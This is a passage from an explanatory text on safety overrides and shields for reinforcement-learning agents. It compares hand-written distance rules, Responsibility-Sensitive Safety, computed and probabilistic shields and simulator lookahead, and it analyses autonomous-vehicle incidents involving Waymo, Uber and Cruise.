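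The leader can also stop faster than its brakes allow, for example by hitting a stationary lorry. If it stopped almost instantly, the car behind would need a gap of 105 metres instead of 66. With a gap of exactly 66 metres, it would hit the leader at about 22 m/s.

With RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes an accident and can make up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. They point out that avoiding every situation in which the car could be hit would mean staying in the car park, since a car with others on all sides cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. RSS therefore does not guarantee that a car will never be in an accident.

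They prefer a proof to a test record because serious accidents are rare. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing through test driving alone that a car was a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and the test would have to start again after any change to the car's planning software.

### The cost of larger gaps

A longer safe distance protects against harder braking but leaves fewer gaps the car can use. The following table compares the distances under the two rules, using Ford's published thresholds. The RSS figures assume a one-second reaction time, no acceleration, and braking of 8 m/s² for the leader and 6 m/s² for the car behind, reduced to 4 m/s² on a wet road. The last row adds the distances ahead and behind to a 5-metre car length, with all cars at the same speed.

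| Situation | Ford rule | RSS, dry road | RSS, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 10 m/s, leader at 5 m/s | 30 m | 17 m | 21 m |
| Car at 30 m/s, leader at 25 m/s | 30 m | 66 m | 103 m |
| Both at 30 m/s | 15 m | 49 m | 86 m |
| Space needed to change lane at 30 m/s | 35 m | 103 m | 177 m |

The Ford rule gives the same distance in the first two rows because it uses only the difference between the speeds. It is therefore stricter than RSS in slow traffic, where cars can stop within a few metres, and much more lenient at highway speed. This supports the claim by Baheri and colleagues that hand-written rules may fail to prevent collisions and may also restrict the car more than necessary.

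A rule that requires 103 metres for a lane change would rarely permit one in busy traffic. If the cars in the next lane are 1.3 seconds apart, the gaps between them are 39 metres. A car that waited for a long enough gap could miss its exit. Other drivers would also keep moving into the 49 metres it left in front, and it would have to slow down each time to restore the distance.

An automated car can recover some of this space by reacting faster. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, it needs only about 25 metres behind a leader at the same speed, but after a lane change the driver behind it still needs 49. The engineer could also assume that leaders brake less hard, which shortens every distance, but the car could then hit a leader that brakes harder than assumed. If the engineer assumed that leaders can stop instantly, the car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz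 and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine how much caution drivers may expect of each other.

In *Safe and Rule-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, Zhang, Kacem and colleagues measured both the benefits and drawbacks of an RSS override. They trained Double DQN networks to cross a simulated intersection without traffic lights, where drivers must give way to traffic from the right. The override braked if RSS classed the situation as dangerous and the network did not choose to brake. Unlike the Ford rule, it never replaced braking with a weaker action.

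All four networks in the table below also earned a reward for giving way. "Penalty" means a network lost reward for every moment it spent in a dangerous situation without braking. Each network completed 2,000 test episodes of up to 60 seconds.

| System | Collisions | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| No override or penalty | 2.9% | none |
| Penalty only | 11.7% | about 0.1% |
| Override only | 0% | 3.6% |
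| Override and penalty | 0% | 1.4% |

The override eliminated the collisions in these tests but made some crossings take too long. The penalty alone made matters worse. According to Zhang and colleagues, once the car had crossed the stop line, the network would drive on to avoid the penalty instead of waiting for the other car.

With no collisions in 2,000 episodes, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.15% per episode, at 95% confidence. The result also doesn't carry over directly to highways. The car drove at no more than 5 m/s, and braking at 6 m/s² stops it from that speed in about 2 metres, so braking was a dependable fallback. At 30 m/s the same braking takes 75 metres, so a late intervention is much harder to recover from.

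### Predicting danger during training

Baheri and colleagues kept Ford's distance rule and fallback but tried to make the network itself more cautious. Their network has eight actions and 20 inputs, since the inputs leave out the sideways movements. They added a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence of observations, to predict how the traffic would develop.

They first trained an agent without this predictor and recorded its driving. They used the recordings to train the recurrent network to predict the next several states from the preceding states and actions. They then trained a new agent, which received a large penalty if any of the states predicted after an action broke the distance rule. The penalty discouraged actions that would lead to a dangerous gap a few seconds later, even if the gap was still acceptable at the time.

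Baheri and colleagues trained the agents on 3,500 episodes, then evaluated them 3,000 times in traffic of varying density. The agent trained with the predictor had significantly fewer collisions than the one trained with the distance rule alone. The predictor did not eliminate collisions, and they became more frequent as the number of cars grew. The researchers show the counts only in a bar chart and acknowledge that even a single collision is unacceptable.

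Unlike the first Ford study, this one provides direct evidence of collisions with a hand-written override in place, because the agent with only the distance rule still crashed. It does not show which collisions the override should have prevented. Some may have followed actions that satisfied the rule, and others may have happened because the fallback braked too late.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from prediction. The agent with the predictor received more penalties, and a larger penalty for small gaps might have made the agent without it more cautious too, but Baheri and colleagues did not test this. The predictor also applies the same distance rule to future states. With the thresholds of the first Ford study, a car 16 metres behind a leader at the same speed satisfies that rule, so the agent would be penalised for this gap only if the predictor predicted that it would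 shrink. The predictor learned from simulated traffic, so it is unlikely to predict sudden braking that the simulated drivers rarely or never did.

The test was small by the standards of road safety. It covered 3,000 episodes of at most 200 steps, which is no more than 167 hours of driving if each step lasted one second, as in the first Ford study. Even if there had been no collisions, the test would have shown only that the collision rate was below about one in 1,000 episodes, at 95% confidence.

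### Combinations from 2026

Recent systems still combine Q-networks with hand-written rules. *SARAD* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Q-network's random exploration during training with actions suggested by a language model. A second, smaller language model estimates the probability of a collision. When that probability exceeds a threshold, hand-written rules such as emergency braking or staying in lane take over.

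Wu and colleagues trained the collision predictor on 20,000 examples from the last three frames before a crash and 20,000 safe ones. If the frames are one second apart, like the decisions in their prompts, the dangerous examples may begin too late. A car approaching a stationary lorry at 30 m/s with brakes of 4 m/s² can no longer stop in time once it is less than 3.75 seconds away. Its last three frames would all come after that point, so the predictor would learn to recognise crashes that braking can no longer prevent.

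Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, use rules to choose among up to 11 Q-networks. The first network picks from four actions: speed up, hold speed, slow down or change lane. If a safe-distance table rules out its choice, a second network, trained without that action, picks from the other three. If that choice is also ruled out, a third network picks from the remaining two. The replacement action therefore usually comes from a trained network instead of being a fixed response. Yan and colleagues report better safety and efficiency than earlier methods in simulated two-lane traffic, where the simulator gave the system every car's exact position.

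The table checks the distances to the cars ahead and behind in both lanes. If the gap ahead is too small, it forbids speeding up, and if the gap behind is too small, it forbids slowing down. When both gaps are too small and a lane change is also unsafe, the only action left is to hold speed. In that situation, a car travelling at 30 m/s, 25 metres behind another travelling at 25 m/s, would hit the car ahead after five seconds unless something else changed.

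RSS avoids this conflict by making each driver responsible for the gap ahead, so the car would have to brake even with another close behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a car's duties could contradict each other if it also had to accelerate away from fast traffic behind it. A car that follows their rule may still be hit if the driver behind is too close to stop.

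## Why a fixed list of rules leaves situations uncovered

The Ford engineers could correct their override's late braking with a better distance formula, such as the one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Other gaps would remain, because an override needs more than a correct formula to prevent harm.

### Six premises

Suppose a system starts in a state from which it can still avoid harm. A hand-written override will prevent all harm from then on if six things hold at every step:

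1. The variables in the rules capture every relevant hazard.
2. The measurements of those variables are right.
3. Other agents behave as the rules assume.
4. The override acts while a safe action still exists.
5. The fallback action is safe in that situation.
6. The rules do not conflict, so at least one action satisfies them all.

If all six premises hold now, the system's next action leads to another state from which it can avoid harm, and the same reasoning applies there. An engineer can check the last three against a model of the system, but the first three are about whether that model matches the world, which checking rules against the model cannot establish.

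A false premise creates a coverage gap, in which nothing corrects the network if it chooses an unsafe action. This doesn't always lead to harm, because the network may choose a safe action.

Several of the cases below involve self-driving cars on public roads. As far as public records show, no Q-network drove any of these cars. The cars combined predictions about traffic with programmed responses, so the cases can show how the premises fail in practice, but not how often a car driven by a Q-network with an override would crash.

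### Hazards that the rules leave out

The Ford rules cover only lane edges and other cars. A ladder that has fallen off a lorry appears neither in the rules nor in the network's inputs, so the car can satisfy every rule and still hit the ladder at full speed. An extra input for objects on the road would cover the ladder but not black ice, and engineers can add only the hazards they have thought of.

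The best defence is to keep the system away from places and conditions where unlisted hazards occur. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. A robot in a fenced warehouse doesn't need a rule about children as long as the fence keeps them out.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, used this defence in 2026. Its cars had driven into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, and it took them off freeways while it worked on a fix. The new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them higher among freeway hazards and slows the car when it may be in one, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, which Waymo filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June.

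In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after a series of incidents in active construction zones. Waymo then issued another recall because its cars could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. A restriction protects people only while it is in force, so the company that lifts it has to be right that its cars can now handle the situations that led to it.

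### Wrong measurements

Sensors make small errors all the time, and a margin can absorb them. Suppose the sensors can overstate the gap *d* in Ford's distance rule by up to δ and understate the closing speed *v* by up to ν. The true values are certain to satisfy the rule if the measured values $\hat d$ and $\hat v$ satisfy

$$\hat d-T_{\min}\hat v>d_{\min}+\delta+T_{\min}\nu$$

If sensor errors can reach 2 metres and 1 m/s, and $T_{\min}$ is Ford's three seconds, the minimum gap rises from 15 to 20 metres. The car then brakes a little earlier than it would with perfect sensors and skips some lane changes.

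A margin works only if the engineer knows how large the errors can be. It doesn't help if the sensors miss an object completely or the software mistakes it for something else. Waymo's second recall of November 2026 followed a collision of this kind. One of its cars was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer from view. A rule to obey the officer could not have been applied while the officer was hidden. A program can store a signal the officer gave a few seconds ago, but the engineer has to decide how long that signal stays valid.

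### Other drivers

The Ford rules can fail even when every driver behaves reasonably. Suppose the car is in the left lane of a three-lane highway, level with another car in the right lane, and the middle lane is empty. Both cars start to move into it. The lane-change rule doesn't check the far lane, so it lets the manoeuvre begin.

The rule can block the lane change only once the other car counts as being in the middle lane. Suppose this happens when the other car's centre crosses the line, and both lane changes take five seconds. The centre then crosses after two and a half seconds, but the rule runs only once a second, so it sends the car back after three. If lanes are 3.7 metres wide and cars 1.8 metres wide, the two cars are by then little more than a metre apart.

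An engineer can cover this case by also checking the lane beyond the target lane. A more general solution is to assume worse behaviour from every other vehicle, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does for the braking of the vehicle ahead, but this requires more distance between vehicles.

### Rules that act too late

An override needs only one formula to brake in time for a stationary lorry. When there are several moving dangers, it is much harder to write a rule for when the last safe moment has passed. In *Don't do it*, Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) tested hand-written rules on five such problems: a simple road-crossing game called Crossroad and the Atari games Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders.

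Their rules use the rough direction and distance of objects near the player. In Freeway, for example, one rule forbids moving up when a car is close and directly above. The researchers added the rules to deep Q-learning in two ways. In one version, the agent drew its random exploratory actions only from those the rules allowed, but nothing checked the network's own choices. In the other, the override also checked the network's choices and replaced any forbidden action with a random allowed one.

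In all five games, agents died or collided less often during training with these rules than without them. They also reached higher scores, partly because dying early lowers the score. The best score in Ms. Pac-Man rose from 2,780 to 3,820 when the override checked every action. But the agents still died, and deaths fell much less in some games than in others.

Nikonova and colleagues attribute these gaps to the rules' checking only one step ahead. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man is halfway along a corridor with no side exits, and a ghost enters at each end. Unless she can eat the ghosts, she is already in an unrecoverable state, but every move still satisfies the rules because neither ghost is close. By the time a rule applies, it is too late to save her. The unsafe action was entering the corridor, which the override allowed.

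When no action satisfies the rules, the program picks one at random from all possible actions. This probably causes few of the deaths if harm is already unavoidable by then. Choosing replacement actions at random may matter more, because an action that passes the one-step test can still lead into a trap. The researchers report the deaths only relative to an agent without rules and don't separate these causes.

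The defence is to intervene earlier. For a car that only has to brake, a larger safety distance is enough, but Ms. Pac-Man can be safe near a ghost or trapped even when all the ghosts are far away. Rules for her game would have to account for the maze's shape and the routes the ghosts could take. It is then easier to have a program look ahead through possible sequences of moves, as some of the overrides in the next section do.

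### Fallbacks that don't fit the situation

An override can detect a danger in time and still respond badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that on faster roads, the cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a potentially impassable flooded lane. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle, but a car can still lose control in deep water even if it enters slowly.

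Making the car stop for all standing water would create a different danger, because traffic behind it on a fast road may not expect it to stop. The engineer can write a separate fallback for each kind of situation, but the car then again needs the right variables and accurate measurements to recognise which situation it is in. The alternative is to operate only where one fallback always works, as in the earlier intersection experiment, where the car drove slowly enough for braking to work. Waymo also restricted its service as an interim remedy, tightening the weather limits and updating its maps. NHTSA records that every affected car had these changes by the day of the incident.

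### Rules that conflict

Two sensible rules can leave the agent with no action that satisfies both. In *Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019) give each rule a set of acceptable actions and let the agent take only actions that are in every applicable rule's set. If no such action exists, their program applies none of the rules.

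The safety rules stop protecting a robot when two dangers trigger rules that conflict. Suppose the robot has a cliff on its left and a vehicle approaching from its right. The cliff rule allows only staying put or moving right, and the vehicle rule allows only moving left. No action satisfies both rules, so the program drops them and accepts whatever the network chooses, including a step over the cliff.

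Ranking the rules correctly avoids this. An extended version of the method gives safety rules priority over rules that only speed up learning. To rank two safety rules, the engineer has to decide which danger is worse.

Waymo's cars got such a ranking wrong in the autumn of 2025. They were supposed to stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but they also had a programmed tendency to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which included school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how a car waiting for a school bus could drive on after its software classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

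The cars' behaviour towards priority vehicles predated the failures, which began after a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the way. Testing the two rules together before the release might not have revealed a conflict, because it appeared only when the predictions used by the rules changed.

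Waymo's remedy gave priority to staying stopped for the bus. The company dated the first known failure to 22 September and finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. It reported no collisions from the fault. In this case, rule updates worked as they should, because the company learned from failures that hurt nobody.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. If it is right, the car passed the bus because it acted on a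 person's wrong answer, and the ranking of the rules was no longer the problem.

In November 2026, NHTSA began asking whether the 2025 update had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. Several faults can cause a car to pass a school bus, and an update that corrects one may leave the others.

### The Uber collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It also lists Uber's poor safety risk assessment as a contributing cause. The driving system was designed without an effective safeguard for when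 the operator looked away. Several of the six premises failed in this crash.

The system's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time it changed the label. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was or move along the neighbouring lane.

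The system also acted too late. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason, and the company relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. After the delay, the system would brake at its limit of 7 m/s² only if that could still prevent the collision. It calculated that braking could not, so it sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (about 17 m/s).

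The speeds in the NTSB report let us estimate how much each of these design choices mattered. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at about 19 m/s, about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 8 m/s. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. With that limit in place, removing the delay alone would still have left an impact speed above 13 m/s.

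The rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable treats all collisions as equally bad. The definition of an unrecoverable state has the same weakness if it is an engineer's only guide, because it gives no basis for choosing between actions when none can prevent harm. A fallback for such states needs a measure of how severe the harm will be.

Volvo's own emergency braking system was off at the time. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank commands from both. Switching off Volvo's system avoided a real conflict but removed a useful backup. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the woman's movements, its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the true benefit would probably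 have been smaller.

Uber's test vehicles had travelled this route about 50,000 times. Uber used the system only on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or snow. These limits did not exclude a person crossing between intersections at night. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its label changed and to brake as hard as its limit allowed, even if that would only soften the impact. It also made Volvo's system available during automated driving.

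### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. He advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

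The car's software did not account for the possibility that two other road users might collide. Nearly five seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, it had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. The car continued at about 18 mph and lost track of her after the Nissan hit her. She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Braking at that moment would have prevented that impact, but the car did not send its first braking command until about half a second later.

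A measurement error then made the fallback dangerous. The collision detection system registered a side impact, although the front bumper had hit the pedestrian and she was now under the car. Pulling over after a minor side impact is reasonable because it clears the road. The car began pulling over about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and reached 7.7 mph with her underneath. Her legs were in view of one of its cameras throughout, but the software did not identify them.

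The pull-over might have continued for up to 100 feet. It ended early because her body made a wheel slip, and the car had a rule to slow to a stop when it could not control its motion properly. That rule used no information about pedestrians. An engineer who cannot list every hazard may still be able to list signs that something has gone wrong, such as a wheel that spins when it should grip. A rule triggered by such a sign can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, but here it took effect only after the car had started dragging her.

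The car was trying to reach a stationary state that the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk. He recommends that after a collision a car stay where it is until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath, and that it wait briefly for remote staff. In San Francisco, remote staff had connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving.

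A car that stays put blocks traffic for longer, and Cruise had already faced heavy criticism for this. Remote staff can also make mistakes, as they did with the school bus in Austin. Even so, a short wait would have done very little harm compared with the injuries the pull-over caused.

### Could any list of rules be enough?

These cases support the claim that rule sets in open environments have been incomplete. Baheri and colleagues make a similarly modest claim, that handcrafted rules may not prevent every collision. The claim that no finite set of rules can ever be enough is much stronger. It doesn't follow from the endless variety of situations on a road, because one rule can cover endlessly many situations. A single distance formula, for example, applies to every combination of speeds.

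Zhang and colleagues provide a counterexample in a game played on a grid. The agent has to reach a destination by the shortest route without entering a trap. It loses 1 point per move and 600 for entering a trap, and earns 100 for arriving. The researchers gave a deep Q-learning agent one safety rule, which forbids moving into an adjacent trap and replaces any such move with a random permitted one. The rule stayed active throughout training, and the agent never entered a trap, even before its network had learned anything.

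This one rule satisfies all six premises. The rule covers traps, which are the only hazard in the game, and would work just as well with many more of them. The program has their exact positions, and only the agent moves. A trap harms the agent only if the agent steps into it, so blocking that step is early enough. Every permitted move is safe, so the fallback can pick one at random. Rules can't conflict because there is only one.

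Small changes to the game would break a rule against stepping into traps. If the floor were slippery and one move in ten went sideways, an agent walking alongside a trap would eventually slide into it. The rule would fail because it assumes that every move goes in the chosen direction, not because there are too few rules. The engineer could then forbid squares next to traps, as long as another route existed. The Safety Nets for aircraft likewise leave no gaps at their grid points, because engineers could check every one.

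On public roads, the strong claim has to be limited to cars that do useful driving, because a car with the single rule "never move" would not run into anyone. It also has to exclude collisions that other drivers cause, because no human driver or neural network could prevent all of those either. The question is then whether a finite set of rules could let a car drive usefully and never cause a collision. The accidents don't answer that question, because they show only that particular sets of rules failed.

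The accidents also don't show how common coverage gaps are. Investigators and regulators study failures, so their reports contain little about the journeys on which the rules worked. Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. That could be true even though its rules have repeatedly needed correction, since human drivers make many mistakes too.

The designer of a grid game places every hazard and can list them all. In a fenced warehouse, the operator controls most of the hazards. Nobody controls the hazards on a public road, so an engineer who proves that the rules cover every listed hazard still has no comparable proof that the list is complete.

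## Overrides computed from a model or learned from data

Three of the six premises behind a hand-written override concern the override itself. It must act while a safe action still exists, its fallback action must be safe, and its rules must not conflict. If an engineer can describe how the system moves, a computer can derive an override that meets all three within that description. Otherwise, the engineer can train a neural network to estimate danger from experience. A learned override can respond to situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but its estimates can be wrong for the same reasons as a Q-network's.

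### How a computer derives a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time.

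The computation has five steps:

1. The engineer writes the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always" and "for the next two seconds".
2. The engineer supplies a model that lists every outcome each action could have in each state. Here a state consists of the water level, the valve setting and the time since the last switch.
3. A program marks all states that violate the requirement.
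4. It also marks any state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more.
5. The shield allows an action only if none of its possible outcomes is a marked state.

Könighofer and colleagues describe this as solving a game against an opponent who always picks the worst outcome. The time needed grows in proportion to the model's size.

Suppose the tank holds 98 litres and the valve must stay open for one more second. The level could reach 100, so the program marks that state. In the next round, it marks the state with 96 litres and two seconds to go. Opening the valve at 94 litres could lead to that state a second later, so the shield forbids opening it at 94 litres or more. By the same reasoning, it forbids closing the valve below 4 litres.

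An engineer might instead write a rule that closes the valve when the level reaches 98 litres. This rule would fail if the valve had opened two seconds earlier, at 94 litres, because the valve could not close yet. A rule against opening the valve above 80 litres would prevent that, but it would also forbid safe choices between 80 and 93 litres. The computed shield avoids both problems. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it forbids an action only if, in the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later action can prevent.

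Because a Q-network ranks all the actions, the shield can replace a forbidden action with the next one in the ranking instead of a fixed fallback such as braking. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a deep Q-learning agent to drive a simulated car around a block. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. This was enough because the car moved 3 pixels and could turn 7.5 degrees per step, so its turning radius was about 23 pixels. Computing the shield took two seconds. The agent never crashed with the shield, but without it was still crashing at the end of training.

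### Where the guarantee ends

A shield enforces only the requirement the engineer wrote down. Alshiekh and colleagues also built one for Seaquest, the submarine game. It made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The agent never broke either rule, but its scores did not change. The requirement did not mention the objects that can destroy the submarine, so the shield did not protect against them.

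The model also has to include everything that can happen. If water flowed into the tank at 3 litres per second, the level could pass 100 litres even though the shield had allowed every action correctly. Alshiekh and colleagues only require the shield to work where the model holds, so their method counts behaviour that contradicts the model as a win for the agent, and the shield stops restricting the agent once it detects such behaviour. Könighofer and colleagues advise engineers to define a fallback for states outside the safe set, such as braking, landing or taking the safest action available.

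A shield also depends on accurate measurements. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but can't make a vision system classify an object correctly. In the Uber crash, the driving system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. A shield that relied on the same classifications would have calculated her possible movements incorrectly too.

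The size of the model also limits the method. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle billions of states. The highway network's 27 inputs, at only ten levels each, would give 10²⁷ states. An engineer can leave out variables that don't affect safety. To keep a car from hitting the vehicle ahead, for example, a shield might need only the gap and the two speeds, which at 100 levels each gives a million states. But each further danger the shield has to cover, such as cars in other lanes, multiplies that number.

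A computation that assumes the worst outcome can leave no safe action. If the model allows another driver to swerve into the car at any moment, almost every state on a busy road is marked unsafe. The engineer then has to exclude some of that behaviour from the model, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does, or accept some risk.

### Shields that accept a small risk

A probabilistic shield uses a model that gives the probability of each outcome. It allows an action if the agent could still keep the chance of harm within the next *h* steps at or below a threshold ε. Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of harm within *h* steps from state *s*. This probability is 1 in a harmful state. In any other state, $x_0(s)=0$ and

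$$x_h(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_{h-1}(s')$$

The program calculates these values one step at a time, starting from $x_0$. The shield then allows action *a* if the sum for that action is at most ε.

With a threshold of 1% and a lookahead of at least ten steps, such a shield would block the lane change with a 5% crash risk ten steps later, whatever score the Q-network gave it. A shield that looked only five steps ahead would allow the lane change because no crash could happen within that time.

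The threshold applies to each decision separately, so it does not limit the total risk. Könighofer and colleagues show this with an agent that makes four decisions, each between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of harm. If the threshold is 10% over four steps, the shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could choose the harmless action from then on. An agent that takes the risk all four times comes to harm with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

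Könighofer and colleagues trained an agent to fly a delivery drone between buildings. In each cell of the map, the wind had a 5% chance of blowing the drone off course. Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest route, which ran close to a building. With a shield threshold of 3% or 5%, it still flew between the buildings but kept further away from them. With a threshold of zero, it took a long detour around them and earned less reward.

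### Looking ahead in a simulator

Atari games have no convenient model for computing a shield in advance, because their rules are hidden inside the game program. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021), the override runs the game itself to determine where each action leads.

They began by testing how safely seven existing trained agents played. These included a deep Q-learning agent (DQN) and IQN, a later version that estimates the distribution of returns instead of only the average. They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, ranging from "do not lose a life" to "do not let the gun overheat". For each agent and property, they ran the game from 30 starting points. An agent failed a property if it violated it in any of these runs.

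All seven agents failed the same 24 of the 43 properties, and only four properties were satisfied by all of them. The agents passed 72 of 301 tests, or 24%. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, but the correlation was only 0.69. All seven let the gun overheat in Assault, although they could have prevented it by not firing for a moment. Three of the four properties that every agent satisfied were ones an agent could hardly score without, such as hitting at least one pin in Bowling.

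Before each action, the override simulates the next *H* steps using the agent's own choices. If they cause no violation, it lets the agent act. Otherwise, it searches other *H*-step sequences of actions and takes the agent's highest-ranked action that starts a sequence without a violation. If it finds none, it returns control to the agent.

With a lookahead of five steps and no further training, DQN and IQN satisfied every "shallow" property, meaning those whose violations an agent can still avoid within the last ten frames. But DQN still had no safe runs for 26 of the 43 properties, and IQN had none for 21. In Bowling, for example, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw that caused the miss. The measure may hide some improvement, since a run in which the agent lost one life counts the same as one in which it lost three.

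A short lookahead can also approve an action that makes harm unavoidable. The car travelling at 30 m/s, 120 metres from a stationary lorry, hits the lorry after about 5.1 seconds if it holds its speed for one second and then brakes fully. At one decision per second, an override that looks five steps ahead finds a sequence without a collision, even though it ends with the car 2 metres from the lorry and still moving at 14 m/s. A six-step lookahead would reject the action.

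Looking further ahead quickly takes much more computation. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five actions and 3.6 trillion of ten. The search usually stops long before trying them all because it tries the agent's own choices first, but Giacobbe and Kroening still found that the computation grew exponentially with the lookahead. A car that chose among 12 actions ten times a second would need 50 steps to look five seconds ahead, which gives about 10⁵⁴ possible sequences.

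Returning control to the original agent matters little in a game when every remaining sequence of actions loses a life. But in a car, some collisions are much worse than others. Under this override, an agent with inaccurate Q-values might still accelerate into an unavoidable crash.

The Atari override can also copy the exact state of the game and run it forward any number of times. An override for a car lacks this advantage because a traffic simulator can only estimate what other drivers will do.

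### When the probabilities are uncertain

If an engineer has to estimate the probabilities in a model, errors in the estimates can cause errors in the shield. As with the Q-network's training data, 20 examples of the lane change with a 5% crash risk might include no crash. A shield that used the observed frequency would then calculate the risk as zero and allow the lane change.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with an interval that very likely contains the true probability. The shield then uses the most dangerous probabilities within those intervals. After 20 lane changes without a crash, a 95% interval for the crash risk runs from 0 to about 17%, so a shield with a 1% threshold would still block the lane change. With more data, the intervals shrink and the shield becomes less restrictive.

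All the intervals have to be right at the same time, which requires much more data. If the model has 10,000 possible transitions and the engineer wants 95% confidence that all their intervals are right, the upper limit after 20 harmless trials rises to about 48%. Lowering that limit to 1.3% takes about 1,000 harmless trials.

Their shield also limits the total risk. It starts with a budget equal to the permitted probability of a violation and charges each risky action to it. In the earlier example with four decisions, the budget is 10%. Taking the risky action once uses all of it, because

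$$0.1\times1+0.9\times0=0.1$$

The 1 stands for the harmful outcome, and the 0 is the budget that remains if no harm occurs. With no budget left, the agent must choose the harmless action in all later decisions, so the total risk stays at 10%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that an agent under this shield meets the safety requirement with the chosen confidence. The proof requires a finite model of everything relevant to safety and samples of every action in every state of that model. In their experiments, the samples came from a simulator. No number of samples can prove that an unseen outcome is impossible, so the engineer has to know in advance which outcomes are possible or assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability.

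They tested the method on a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Their shields met the required level of safety, while shields based on point estimates often failed to with small or moderate numbers of samples. With very few samples, the intervals in one version of Pacman were so wide that the program could not construct a robust shield. The tests are a weak check, so the case for the method rests mainly on the proof. Each of the three training runs had only 15 evaluation episodes, and even 45 episodes without a violation would be consistent with a true violation rate of about 6%.

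Many real systems can't be put into every state to collect samples. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect the data while the agent learns. They assume the engineer knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Every 1,000 episodes, their program updates its estimates of these probabilities and computes a new shield. If no action meets the risk threshold, the shield allows any action whose estimated safety is within one percentage point of the best available.

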